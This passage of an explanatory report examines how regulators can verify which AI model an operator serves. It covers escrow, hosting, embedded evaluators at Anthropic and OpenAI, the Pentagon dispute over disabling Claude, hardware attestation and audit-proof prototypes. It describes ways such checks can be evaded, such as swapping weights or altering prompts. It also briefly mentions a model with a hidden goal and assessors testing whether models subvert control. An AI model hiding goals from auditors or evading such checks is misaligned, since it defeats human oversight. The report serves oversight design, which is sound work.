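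The deposit proves that these files existed on the day the agent received them, but not that the operator is serving them. If the owner deposits the approved model on 10 March and switches the public service to another model on 12 March, the deposited files still have the same hash, so the agent notices nothing. The deposit also doesn't show which model the public was using on 10 March, unless someone compared the deposited model with the public one that day.

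The deposit is still useful as a reference copy. If the regulator suspects a substitution in June, it can send the same questions to the copy and the public service and compare the answers. A second auditor could also repeat the March tests after the owner has retired the model, which Facchini could not do for two of the four models in the startup study. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said in October that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

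No working escrow scheme for the weights of a leading proprietary model appears to be public. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, but it keeps them itself. Owners have reason to resist escrow, since their weights are extremely valuable and a second copy gives thieves a second target. Open-weight models don't need escrow, because their developers publish the weights and a regulator can keep its own copy.

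Even a complete and tested deposit gives the regulator little control. The owner can change the model on its own servers without asking the agent, and the agent can't stop the service by withholding its copy, because the service doesn't use that copy. A law could require the owner to deposit each version before releasing it, but someone would still have to check that the released version matches the deposited one. The agent controls what users get only if it supplies or runs the deposited version itself, which is much of a host's job.

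### A host between the owner and the users

Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers customers models from Anthropic and other developers. Amazon's user guide for Bedrock describes how it keeps developers from seeing customers' data. After a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies it and the software that runs it into a separate account, with one account for each developer in each region where Bedrock operates. Amazon's staff run the account and the developer has no access to it, so the developer cannot read customers' prompts, the model's replies or Bedrock's logs.

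This gives Amazon much more power over the model than an escrow agent would have. The developer can train a new version, but Bedrock's customers get it only after Amazon installs it. Amazon can also take a model out of service. Because it holds the files, it could check them against the hash of an audited model.

But Amazon designed this separation to protect its customers' privacy, and a regulator would need more from it. Outsiders still have to trust Amazon about which files it is running, unless the hardware can attest to them. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it has a conflict of interest similar to Oracle's at TikTok.

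The host also controls only its own service. If Amazon refuses an update to Claude, Anthropic can still release it on claude.ai and through other clouds. To control the model everywhere, a regulator would need every host, including the owner, to cooperate.

### Could Anthropic switch off Claude at the Pentagon?

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested how much control an owner keeps over a model running in someone else's network. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they later disagreed over what the military could use Claude for. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon would only contract with companies that accepted "any lawful use".

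On 4 March 2026 the company received a letter confirming that the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He wrote that the government had never before applied this label to an American company. He read the letter as covering only the use of Claude in direct connection with Pentagon contracts.

The government defended the designation in a court filing later that month, arguing that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during military operations if the company objected to what the military was doing. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* also quotes the government's claim that AI systems are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation".

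Anthropic replied that it had no such power. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, told the court on 20 March that the company "does not have the access required to disable the technology" or alter its behaviour before or during operations. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that he also said the company had never been able to shut off access.

The company repeated this in an April filing to the federal appeals court in Washington. Newsday reported the company's claim that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is in the Pentagon's classified networks. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* that the company also said it has no visibility into the deployed model and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

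Anthropic's argument is strongest for a model that is already installed. If the Pentagon controls the network and Anthropic has no access to it, Anthropic can't switch the model off or replace it. The company had much more power over its own service in June, when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic owns the models in both cases, so the difference comes from who runs the computers.

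The government's argument is more convincing for the next version. Anthropic trains it, so anything the company put into the weights would arrive with the delivery, without the company needing access to the network. The Pentagon's right to test a new model helps, but in the experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, the team that could only question the model failed to find its hidden goal. The Pentagon may be able to do more than ask questions, but it would still struggle to prove that a model contains nothing harmful.

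An owner can also pressure a customer without tampering, by withholding new versions. In February, Amodei tried to reassure the Pentagon on this point, promising to keep the models available for as long as required and to help with a smooth move to another provider.

If Anthropic can't see what happens in a classified network, its own rules are also harder to enforce. It can't check whether the military is using Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, or whether someone has changed the system prompt. Although Anthropic owns the model, it then needs proof from the operator, as an outside party would.

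Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, and the courts have reached different results. In the California case, Anthropic argued at a hearing before Judge Rita Lin that the government was punishing it for protected speech, Lawfare reported. In August, Lin ruled that the designation in that case was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company. She saw the government's continued pursuit of a contract with Anthropic as inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

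On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in continuing to integrate Claude into its systems (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The court found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening what can count as a supply chain risk.

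Having sufficient grounds to see a risk requires less evidence than proving that Anthropic could reach into a classified network and switch off Claude, so the ruling doesn't refute Ramasamy's technical account. But it does show that a customer may refuse to rely on an owner's statement that it has no access, even one made in court.

### Assessors inside Anthropic

Escrow agents and hosts deal mainly with finished models, while a resident assessor can watch the owner make one. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who follow a model through training, see how the company decides to deploy it, and speak directly to employees. They might learn of a planned change before it reaches users, whereas an outsider comparing files could discover it only afterwards.

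Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, now had a team with employee-like access to the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions.

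Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices. They have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories, and EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what falls into them. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

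METR published its first findings under this arrangement on 5 November. In one of them, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR can publicly disagree with its host.

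The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers have some idea of what is missing, but they can't check the missing evidence themselves.

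The British Parliament's business and science committee ran into the same obstacle when it wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

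### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are more limited. They cover four organisations, each with its own assignment.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and gets access to versions of the model saved during training and to records from OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract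 work.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them aligned or under control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

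As an additional restriction, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety test failed in October. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of the test, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the engineer said.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar problems. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce.

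Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI granted or declined. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

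Outside researchers have criticised the terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx said that employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

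### Access without authority

A resident assessor is well placed to check which model the company is serving. It could ask for deployment records, compare hashes and question the engineers who install updates. But no assessor at OpenAI has an announced assignment to confirm that the public gets the model the assessors examined, and METR's first reports on Anthropic deal with risk and the pace of research.

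The published terms also don't appear to let any assessor stop a training run, block an update or take a model out of service. Employee-like access lets METR see roughly what a member of Anthropic's risk team can see, but the company's leaders still decide what to release. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting its acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

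Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The comparison fits the assessors' daily work better than their authority, because bank examiners represent a regulator with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If the two disagree about a release, METR can publish its objections, but Anthropic can go ahead anyway.

METR still has some influence because it can publish its findings. NPR reported that METR's findings on the pace of research at Anthropic had raised concern in the field and led to calls for new regulation. A company that expelled its assessors after a critical report would also attract attention. But this pressure depends on how outsiders react, and they can react only to what the assessors can publish.

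Giving assessors more authority wouldn't solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an assessor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

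Governments could provide the missing authority by turning an evaluator's warning into an order that the company has to obey. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. In the US Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block dangerous models, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

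## Attestation: hardware that reports what it is running

Attestation lets an outside party learn from the hardware which model a company is serving. Without it, a METR employee in Anthropic's offices who asks an engineer, or a regulator who uses legal powers to demand the deployment records, relies on the company's staff and systems for the answer.

Apple's phones already run a check like this before sending a request to the company's AI servers. But Apple and the other companies with such services built them mainly to show that nobody can read users' data. The services only partly solve the separate problem of showing which model answers a request.

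### From the chip's key to the model's key

The chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key and issues a certificate for it. Anyone can check the chip's signatures against the certificate, but only the chip can produce them. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* describes how this works for a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical machine with others. The hardware produces a report on the software in the virtual machine. A separate protected program confirms that the report comes from the same physical machine, then signs it with a key that Intel ultimately vouches for.

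The machine hashes each program before running it and folds the hash into a running total, which nobody can edit afterwards. Suppose a toy machine starts its total at 0. For each program, it doubles the hash, adds that to the total and keeps the last two digits of the sum. If the firmware has the hash 11, the operating system 30 and the model loader 45, the total goes from 0 to 22, then to 82, then to 172, which is shortened to 72.

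If someone alters the operating system so that its hash becomes 31, the total ends at 74 instead. The verifier can tell that something underneath the loading program has changed, even though the program itself is the same.

To request a statement, the verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hashes. The number prevents an operator from passing off an old statement as a new one. The verifier checks the signature, the maker's certificate and the number, then compares the hashes with its reference values. It also needs to know that debugging features are off, because the host's staff could use them to watch or alter the program.

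A server can also require a match before it releases a secret. *Confidential Inference Systems*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes a design for this. The owner stores the model's weights in encrypted form, and a key server holds the decryption key. The protected environment creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and the chip includes the public key in its signed statement. If the statement passes verification, the key server uses that public key to encrypt the decryption key, so that only the environment that requested it can decrypt it.

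### The approved weights and the altered ones

Suppose the regulator wants to check the chatbot it audited in March. The machine hashes its software and the model's weights, and the reference values are 72 for the software and 25 for the weights. The regulator also runs a key server, which holds a key the machine needs to read users' questions.

On 10 June the regulator sends the random number 7402. The chip signs a statement containing 7402, 72 and 25. Everything matches, so the key server releases the key and the chatbot can start.

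On 12 June the operator restarts the machine with altered weights, in which the third number is 5 instead of 4. The regulator sends 1958, and the chip signs a statement containing 1958, 72 and 28. The signature is genuine and the software is correct, but the hash of the weights is 28 instead of 25, so the key server refuses. If the operator changes the 28 to 25, the signature no longer matches the statement. If the operator resends the statement from 10 June, its random number does not match 1958.

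This only works if the machine hashes the weights. Many designs hash only the software, which then loads the weights as data, much as a music player loads a song. With such a design, both statements in the example would contain 72 and nothing about the weights, so the altered model would pass.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loading program because it can stay small, rarely needs to change and works with many different models. But because it works with many models, its hash doesn't identify which one it has loaded. Giving the key to the weights only to approved software ensures that no other software gets those weights, but the approved software might also accept other weights, so this doesn't identify the model either.

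In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the owner encrypts and signs the weights before distributing them. A loading program could then reject weights that lack the right signature, which would stop an outsider from swapping them. But the owner could also sign replacement weights, so a regulator would want the check to include its own signature or reference value.

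Control is harder still if the owner also operates the service. It trained the model, so it normally has an unencrypted copy that it can run on ordinary machines without asking for a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to keep the weights even from their owner. The owner can destroy the unencrypted copy after preparing the encrypted one, or train the model inside a protected environment from the start. They suggest this for models so dangerous that their theft would be a serious threat, not as a tool for regulators, but it would make a regulator's refusal to release the key much more effective.

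### Extending the protection to GPUs

Large AI models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerators, which are separate from the main processor. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that protecting the main processor is not enough, because requests and weights pass through the GPU's memory.

According to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode, which isolates and encrypts the code and data on the chip. The main processor handles unencrypted requests and weights before they reach the GPU, so it needs its own protected environment. The two chips exchange data over an encrypted channel.

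A valid statement from the main processor does not show that the GPU is genuine or in its confidential mode, so the regulator needs a statement from each chip. The security company CENSUS tested a combination of Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs on Google's cloud. It checked the processor with Intel's attestation service and the GPU with NVIDIA's, so it had to rely on both chip makers.

Some accelerators lack these features, but the host can still attach them to the main processor's protected environment and block other programs from reaching them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Their design also doesn't cover the connections between accelerators, which matter because the largest models run on many chips at once.

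### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the user's own device checks a server's software before sending it a request. Apple publishes the hashes of all the code in each release in a public log, and it cannot remove an entry without detection. Each server attests to its software, and the device encrypts its request only for servers whose hashes match a release in the log. If Apple ran unlisted software on a server, users' devices would not send that server any requests.

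This is better than having one inspector check one machine, because every user's device acts as a verifier. Apple also makes it hard to treat one user differently from the rest, so that an attacker cannot steer a particular person's data to a compromised server. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address, and the system that suggests servers does not receive the user's identity. These measures would also make it harder to show an inspector a machine prepared for the inspection.

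Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can download these images, check the log and run the server software in a research environment. The company has published the source code of some important components and offers rewards of up to $1 million for reporting security flaws. A researcher who manages to run unattested code can earn $100,000.

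Outsiders can study the program that runs Apple's model, but they can't examine the model itself. Apple describes the public log as a record of code, and the research environment runs "demonstration models". Apple does write that the model files have the same integrity protection as the code, which should make them hard to tamper with on a running server.

The served configuration may also change separately. The topics listed in Apple's updated security guide, as captured by ConductAtlas, include settings that Apple can change while a server is running and files that the server gets from the cloud. A regulator would have to find out which of these can affect the model's answers and whether the attestation covers them.

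Outside researchers have found some differences between Apple's documents and the running service. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) analysed the software on Apple's devices and built a way to send PCC their own questions. They confirmed that the devices use the PCC protocol, but found that the servers skipped some of the documented checks on the tokens that authorise requests. One of these checks is in Apple's published source code but did not seem to be switched on.

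This finding concerns the tokens that control who can use PCC, not the model, but it shows that reading published code is a poor substitute for testing the service. Dittmar and colleagues also found the same model in all their experiments between December 2025 and early March 2026, despite the announcement of a new one in January. They had to study the model through its replies because Apple does not make it openly accessible.

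The security company Trail of Bits reviewed Apple's plans when they first appeared and called the design far better than many existing ones (*PCC*, 2024). It also mentioned its own research on attacks that replace a model's weights as the software loads them, which is another reason to check the weights as well as the code.

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. The new servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its newer Blackwell generation and run models that Apple and Google built together. Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved, so Apple controls updates even on the servers Google hosts.

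### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, which lets phones use Gemini models in Google's cloud. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes protected environments on AMD processors and a hardened version of Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Google publishes the hashes of the service's application programs before they handle any requests. The document does not mention publishing a hash of the model's weights.

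Google's system also covers some of the served configuration. One set of servers chooses which TPU handles a request, and another filters the model's answers. Both run in protected environments, and the servers check each other's credentials before exchanging data. In principle, a verifier could use this to confirm which programs route requests and filter answers, as well as which program runs the model.

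At launch, however, Google did most of the checking. A central Google system checks each server's attestation against internal reference values, and the phone trusts a key that Google lets only approved servers use. This makes it difficult for a dishonest employee to add a modified server, but it gives little protection if Google decides to approve one.

The security company NCC Group reached much the same conclusion. Ten of its consultants spent 100 person-days on a review, which Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. The consultants reported 11 findings and rated none above medium risk. They concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They considered that exception unavoidable because Google designs the hardware that has to read the data.

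The review did not cover the AMD-based platform or the phone apps. NCC Group's consultants did not have permission to examine certain internal systems directly, so Google demonstrated them over a shared screen. Anderson and colleagues noted that only Google and auditors it admitted could check whether someone had compromised the system. They were also unsure whether the log covered all the configuration files that might affect security.

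Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases and to open more of its software to inspection. This would reduce reliance on Google's internal checks. A regulator who wanted to verify which model is running would also need the evidence to include the weights.

### Meta, Anthropic and Cohere

Meta built a service called Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* discusses this service and explains that such services can also encrypt a model's weights so they can be read only inside the protected environment. Someone trying to steal the weights would then have to break the same protections that keep users' messages private.

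sysdesign-wiki's *TEE-for-private-AI-inference* summarises the general design behind services like these. The user's app compares the hash of the server's program with a public log and releases the keys for the session only if it finds a match. This identifies the program. For Meta's system to confirm which model WhatsApp is using, the measured program would have to include the weights or check them itself.

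Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design that was then still research. A small, trusted loading program runs in its own virtual machine, while most of the software that runs Claude stays outside and can change often. A security chip measures each stage of the machine's start-up, and a key server then determines whether to release the keys.

The loading program accepts only code that Anthropic's build system has signed after several Anthropic engineers have reviewed it. But the program works with any model architecture, so its hash doesn't identify Claude's weights or the software outside the protected part. Anthropic said it was exploring whether other parties could validate the code and run independent key servers. A regulator could be one of those parties.

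Anthropic also suggested that the loading program might one day refuse to run a model without a signature from a safety classifier. The check would then cover part of the served configuration. If an operator quietly removed the classifier, the model would stop answering, and the regulator would not have to discover the change by testing.

The Canadian AI company Cohere offers Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs in a protected virtual machine and uses Intel's attestation service. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the goal is that nobody involved in running the service, including Cohere, can read a customer's requests or the model's replies while the service is running. This is another promise about privacy, and Cohere could keep it regardless of which model gives the replies.

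### What a privacy check shows about the model

A regulator could still learn a good deal from these systems. Apple's log would help it notice new software, and a valid attestation makes it hard for a host's staff to secretly alter the program. If the program contains the routing rules or a filter, the regulator can confirm that those are unchanged too.

Suppose, though, that on 12 June the operator replaces the weights but leaves the software alone. Users' questions are as private as before, so a check that covers only the privacy promise would still pass, even though the public now gets a model that nobody has audited.

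The designers also had different threats in mind from those a regulator may face. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes how its system keeps a data centre's staff away from a model's weights and keys. The system does not protect against a malicious software image from the model's provider or a compromised administrator in charge of attestation or keys. These exclusions make sense for a provider that wants to protect its model on someone else's machines, but a regulator may need protection against the provider itself.

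The same technology can even strengthen the owner's position. NVIDIA has published a design that lets a model's owner keep exclusive control of the weights on a customer's premises. The customer has the machines but still depends on the owner, who holds the keys and can refuse to release them the next time a machine starts. A regulator could do the same if it held the keys instead. Research prototypes such as Attestable Audits address the regulator's problem more directly by tying the attestation to an audit.

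### Trusting the chip maker

An attestation is only as reliable as the company behind the signing key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who steals the key can produce attestations for software that never ran. InfoQ (2025) quotes a reader who worries that the hardware maker holds the keys and could share access, willingly or under compulsion.

This is a modest problem when a regulator is checking an independent AI company that uses Intel and NVIDIA chips. The company could cheat only with the chip makers' help, and they would risk losing the trust of all their other customers by giving it. The problem is bigger when the operator makes the chip. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for a private AI service on widely available hardware, criticises Apple's original design because the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party.

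Apple partly addresses this criticism in its newer servers in Google's data centres. For components that could leak users' data, Apple says the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so anyone faking the evidence would have to defeat each of them. Apple and Google also record the hardware in a ledger that they can add to but whose past entries they cannot secretly change.

In theory, two cryptographic methods could remove the need to trust the hardware maker. One lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without reading it, and the other splits the work among several companies so that none of them sees all the data. Anderson and colleagues judged both far too slow, because running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle. They concluded that users will have to trust the hardware maker for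 the foreseeable future.

### Closed software and frequent updates

A correct hash shows that the machine is running a particular program, but the verifier also has to know what that program does. Apple publishes its compiled programs but only part of the source code. Dittmar and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reproduce the builds, so they cannot confirm that the source code matches the programs. They can study the compiled programs directly, but that is much more laborious.

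Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that every party should be able to examine the protected program's source code. If one party builds the program alone, the others cannot be sure that the builder added nothing to it. They recommend a reproducible build or, failing that, a detailed comparison of the program with its source code. The parties could also use a program from an independent developer whose work others have checked.

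Checks on a program apply only until its next update. Google says it pushes out frequent updates to fix security and reliability problems. A regulator can tell from a published hash that a program has changed, but not whether the change was a security fix or a new rule for certain users. Under Apple's promise, the image of a release logged on 2 June might not be public until 31 August. Users' devices could accept the release throughout that period, even though outsiders could not yet inspect its image.

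Anthropic's approach keeps the trusted program small, so that the rest of the system can change without weakening the protection of users' data or the weights. This works well for confidentiality but is less useful to a regulator, because the parts that change most often may include the prompts and filters the regulator wants to check.

The regulator also has to remove old reference values. If an approved version turns out to have a security flaw, an attacker could run it and pass the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore warn that the key server must stop releasing keys to retired versions.

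### Requests that go elsewhere

An attestation describes only the machine that produced it. If the regulator connects to a chatbot and gets a valid attestation, another user may still be talking to a different machine. Apple avoids this problem for requests to PCC because each user's device checks the servers before sending anything. An ordinary website has no equivalent check. Apple wrote in 2024 that there was no widely deployed way for a browser to confirm which software an online AI service was running.

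Even on an Apple device, the user may not know which system is handling a request. Software on the device decides whether to use a local model or PCC. Dittmar and colleagues found that the device did not tell the user which it had chosen and offered no setting to use only local models. Users can check afterwards in the Apple Intelligence Report on Apple's devices. Google's Pixel phones similarly list requests to Private AI Compute in a network log.

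This is harder to follow with more providers. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer site, a developer asked how users could learn where PCC had processed a given request, and how routing to other companies' models worked. A regulator would need the same information, because otherwise it might verify one model and miss the requests that go to another.

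### Physical attacks and broken cryptography

Since 2025, researchers have published attacks that can defeat some of these protections if the attacker has physical access to the machine. Chip makers generally don't promise that their products will prevent such attacks, and NVIDIA lists them as an exclusion. This matters more to a regulator than to most customers, because the company the regulator is checking may own the building and have physical access to the machines.

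Apple tries to limit the risk through its supply chain. It says it photographs the components in each of its own PCC servers at high resolution, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the servers again when they reach the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. Anthropic's 2025 design relied on its cloud providers for physical security, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established.

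Attestation also depends on signatures that nobody can forge. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a mathematical breakthrough against the underlying algorithms and advances in quantum computers among the risks. They also warn that if a key server validates the signature incorrectly, an attacker could replace the approved program with a malicious one and still pass the check.

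## Research prototypes that tie an audit to a running model

Apple's and Google's services let a phone check which program a server is running, but they don't connect that program to an audit of the model. A regulator that audits a model in March needs evidence that the same model produced the reply a user gets in June. Researchers have built prototypes that provide this evidence by using protected hardware, mathematical proofs, or reruns of part of the computation. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a verification workshop on the site of the research group FAR.AI, describes proving which model version is running as technically tractable with current methods. The published tests mostly support this, but with high overhead or under narrow conditions.

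### Running the audit inside a protected environment

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, start from a standoff. An owner won't give the auditor its weights, and the auditor won't give the owner its test questions, because the owner could train the model to pass them. In their design, both parties upload encrypted files to a trusted execution environment (TEE), and neither sees the other's. The protocol has three steps:

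1. Preparation, which is optional. A TEE makes a smaller, less precise version of the model and signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions.
2. Audit. The owner uploads the model, and the auditor uploads the test program and questions. The TEE runs the tests in a walled-off area, so that neither party's code can tamper with the result. It then signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
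3. Use. The owner loads the model into a new TEE that serves the public. This TEE compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Every reply comes with a signed statement that ties together the model, the question, the reply and the audit result.

In the running example, the log would link the weights with hash 25 to the March result. If the operator tried to load the altered weights in June, the TEE would calculate a hash of 28 and stop before answering anyone. A user who got a harmful reply from the approved model could keep the signed statement and use it to show the regulator what the audit had missed.

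Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, TEEs that use ordinary processors rather than GPUs. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. To fit it into memory, they had to quantize it, reducing the precision of each weight to four bits. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

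The prototype was very slow, producing 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, while a rented GPU produced 202. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a difference of about 48 times. They report 21.7 times, but that figure matches their price for ordinary processors without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, since the enclave alone roughly doubled the cost. They expect a version on GPUs with a confidential mode to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, but they did not build one.

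The preparation step can change how the model behaves. The quantized model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the more precise version on the GPU. The design allows an owner to audit the quantized version and serve the more precise one. The signed statement proves that one came from the other, but not that they behave alike. A regulator that wants the public to get the audited model would have to require the owner to audit and serve the same file.

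Everyone also has to trust Amazon, which makes the hardware and vouches for its signatures. The parties could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and compare the results, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a single broken TEE could then leak the weights or the test questions. The method also works only for tests that a program can run and score, so it couldn't reproduce a review like METR's at Anthropic, which depends partly on conversations with staff.

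### Proving a reply with mathematics

A cryptographic proof can remove a verifier's need to trust the hardware maker. The operator publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes one exact set of weights without revealing them. The operator then sends each reply with a proof that the committed weights produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

For an audit, the regulator would ask for proofs covering both the replies it examines in March and the replies users get in June. If all the proofs are valid for the same commitment, the regulator can tell that the replies came from the same weights without seeing them.

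A small calculation shows how someone can check such work without redoing all of it. Take the toy model with the weights 3, 1, 4 and 2. Suppose each question consists of four numbers, and the model answers by multiplying each number by the matching weight and adding up the results. The operator claims these answers:

- Question (1, 0, 2, 0): 11
- Question (0, 1, 1, 1): 7
- Question (2, 1, 0, 1): 9

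The verifier picks three random multipliers, 5, 2 and 3, and uses them to merge the questions into one, (11, 5, 12, 5). The model's answer to it is 33 + 5 + 48 + 10 = 96. Merging the claimed answers in the same way gives 55 + 14 + 27, which is also 96, so one calculation has checked all three answers. If the operator had changed the third weight from 4 to 5, it would have claimed 13, 8 and 9, which merge to 108 instead of 96. The operator can't adjust the answers to fit, because it has to state them before it learns the multipliers.

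Real proofs apply this idea to billions of multiplications. The verifier doesn't have the weights, so the operator must also prove that the final calculation used the committed weights. The random numbers come from a hash of the operator's messages, so anyone can check the proof later without contacting the operator. For rounding and similar steps, which don't reduce to sums, the proof shows that each input and its output appear together in a fixed table. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof covering 4,096 tokens needs more than 100 billion of these table lookups.

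### From zkLLM to FlashProve

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, November 2025) described the computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs for language models as prohibitive. Its examples included zkLLM, a 2024 system that had proved the output of a model with 13 billion weights. Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. The figures below come from Solberg's comparison, in which each system ran on a single GPU.

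| System | Model | Tokens in the run | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
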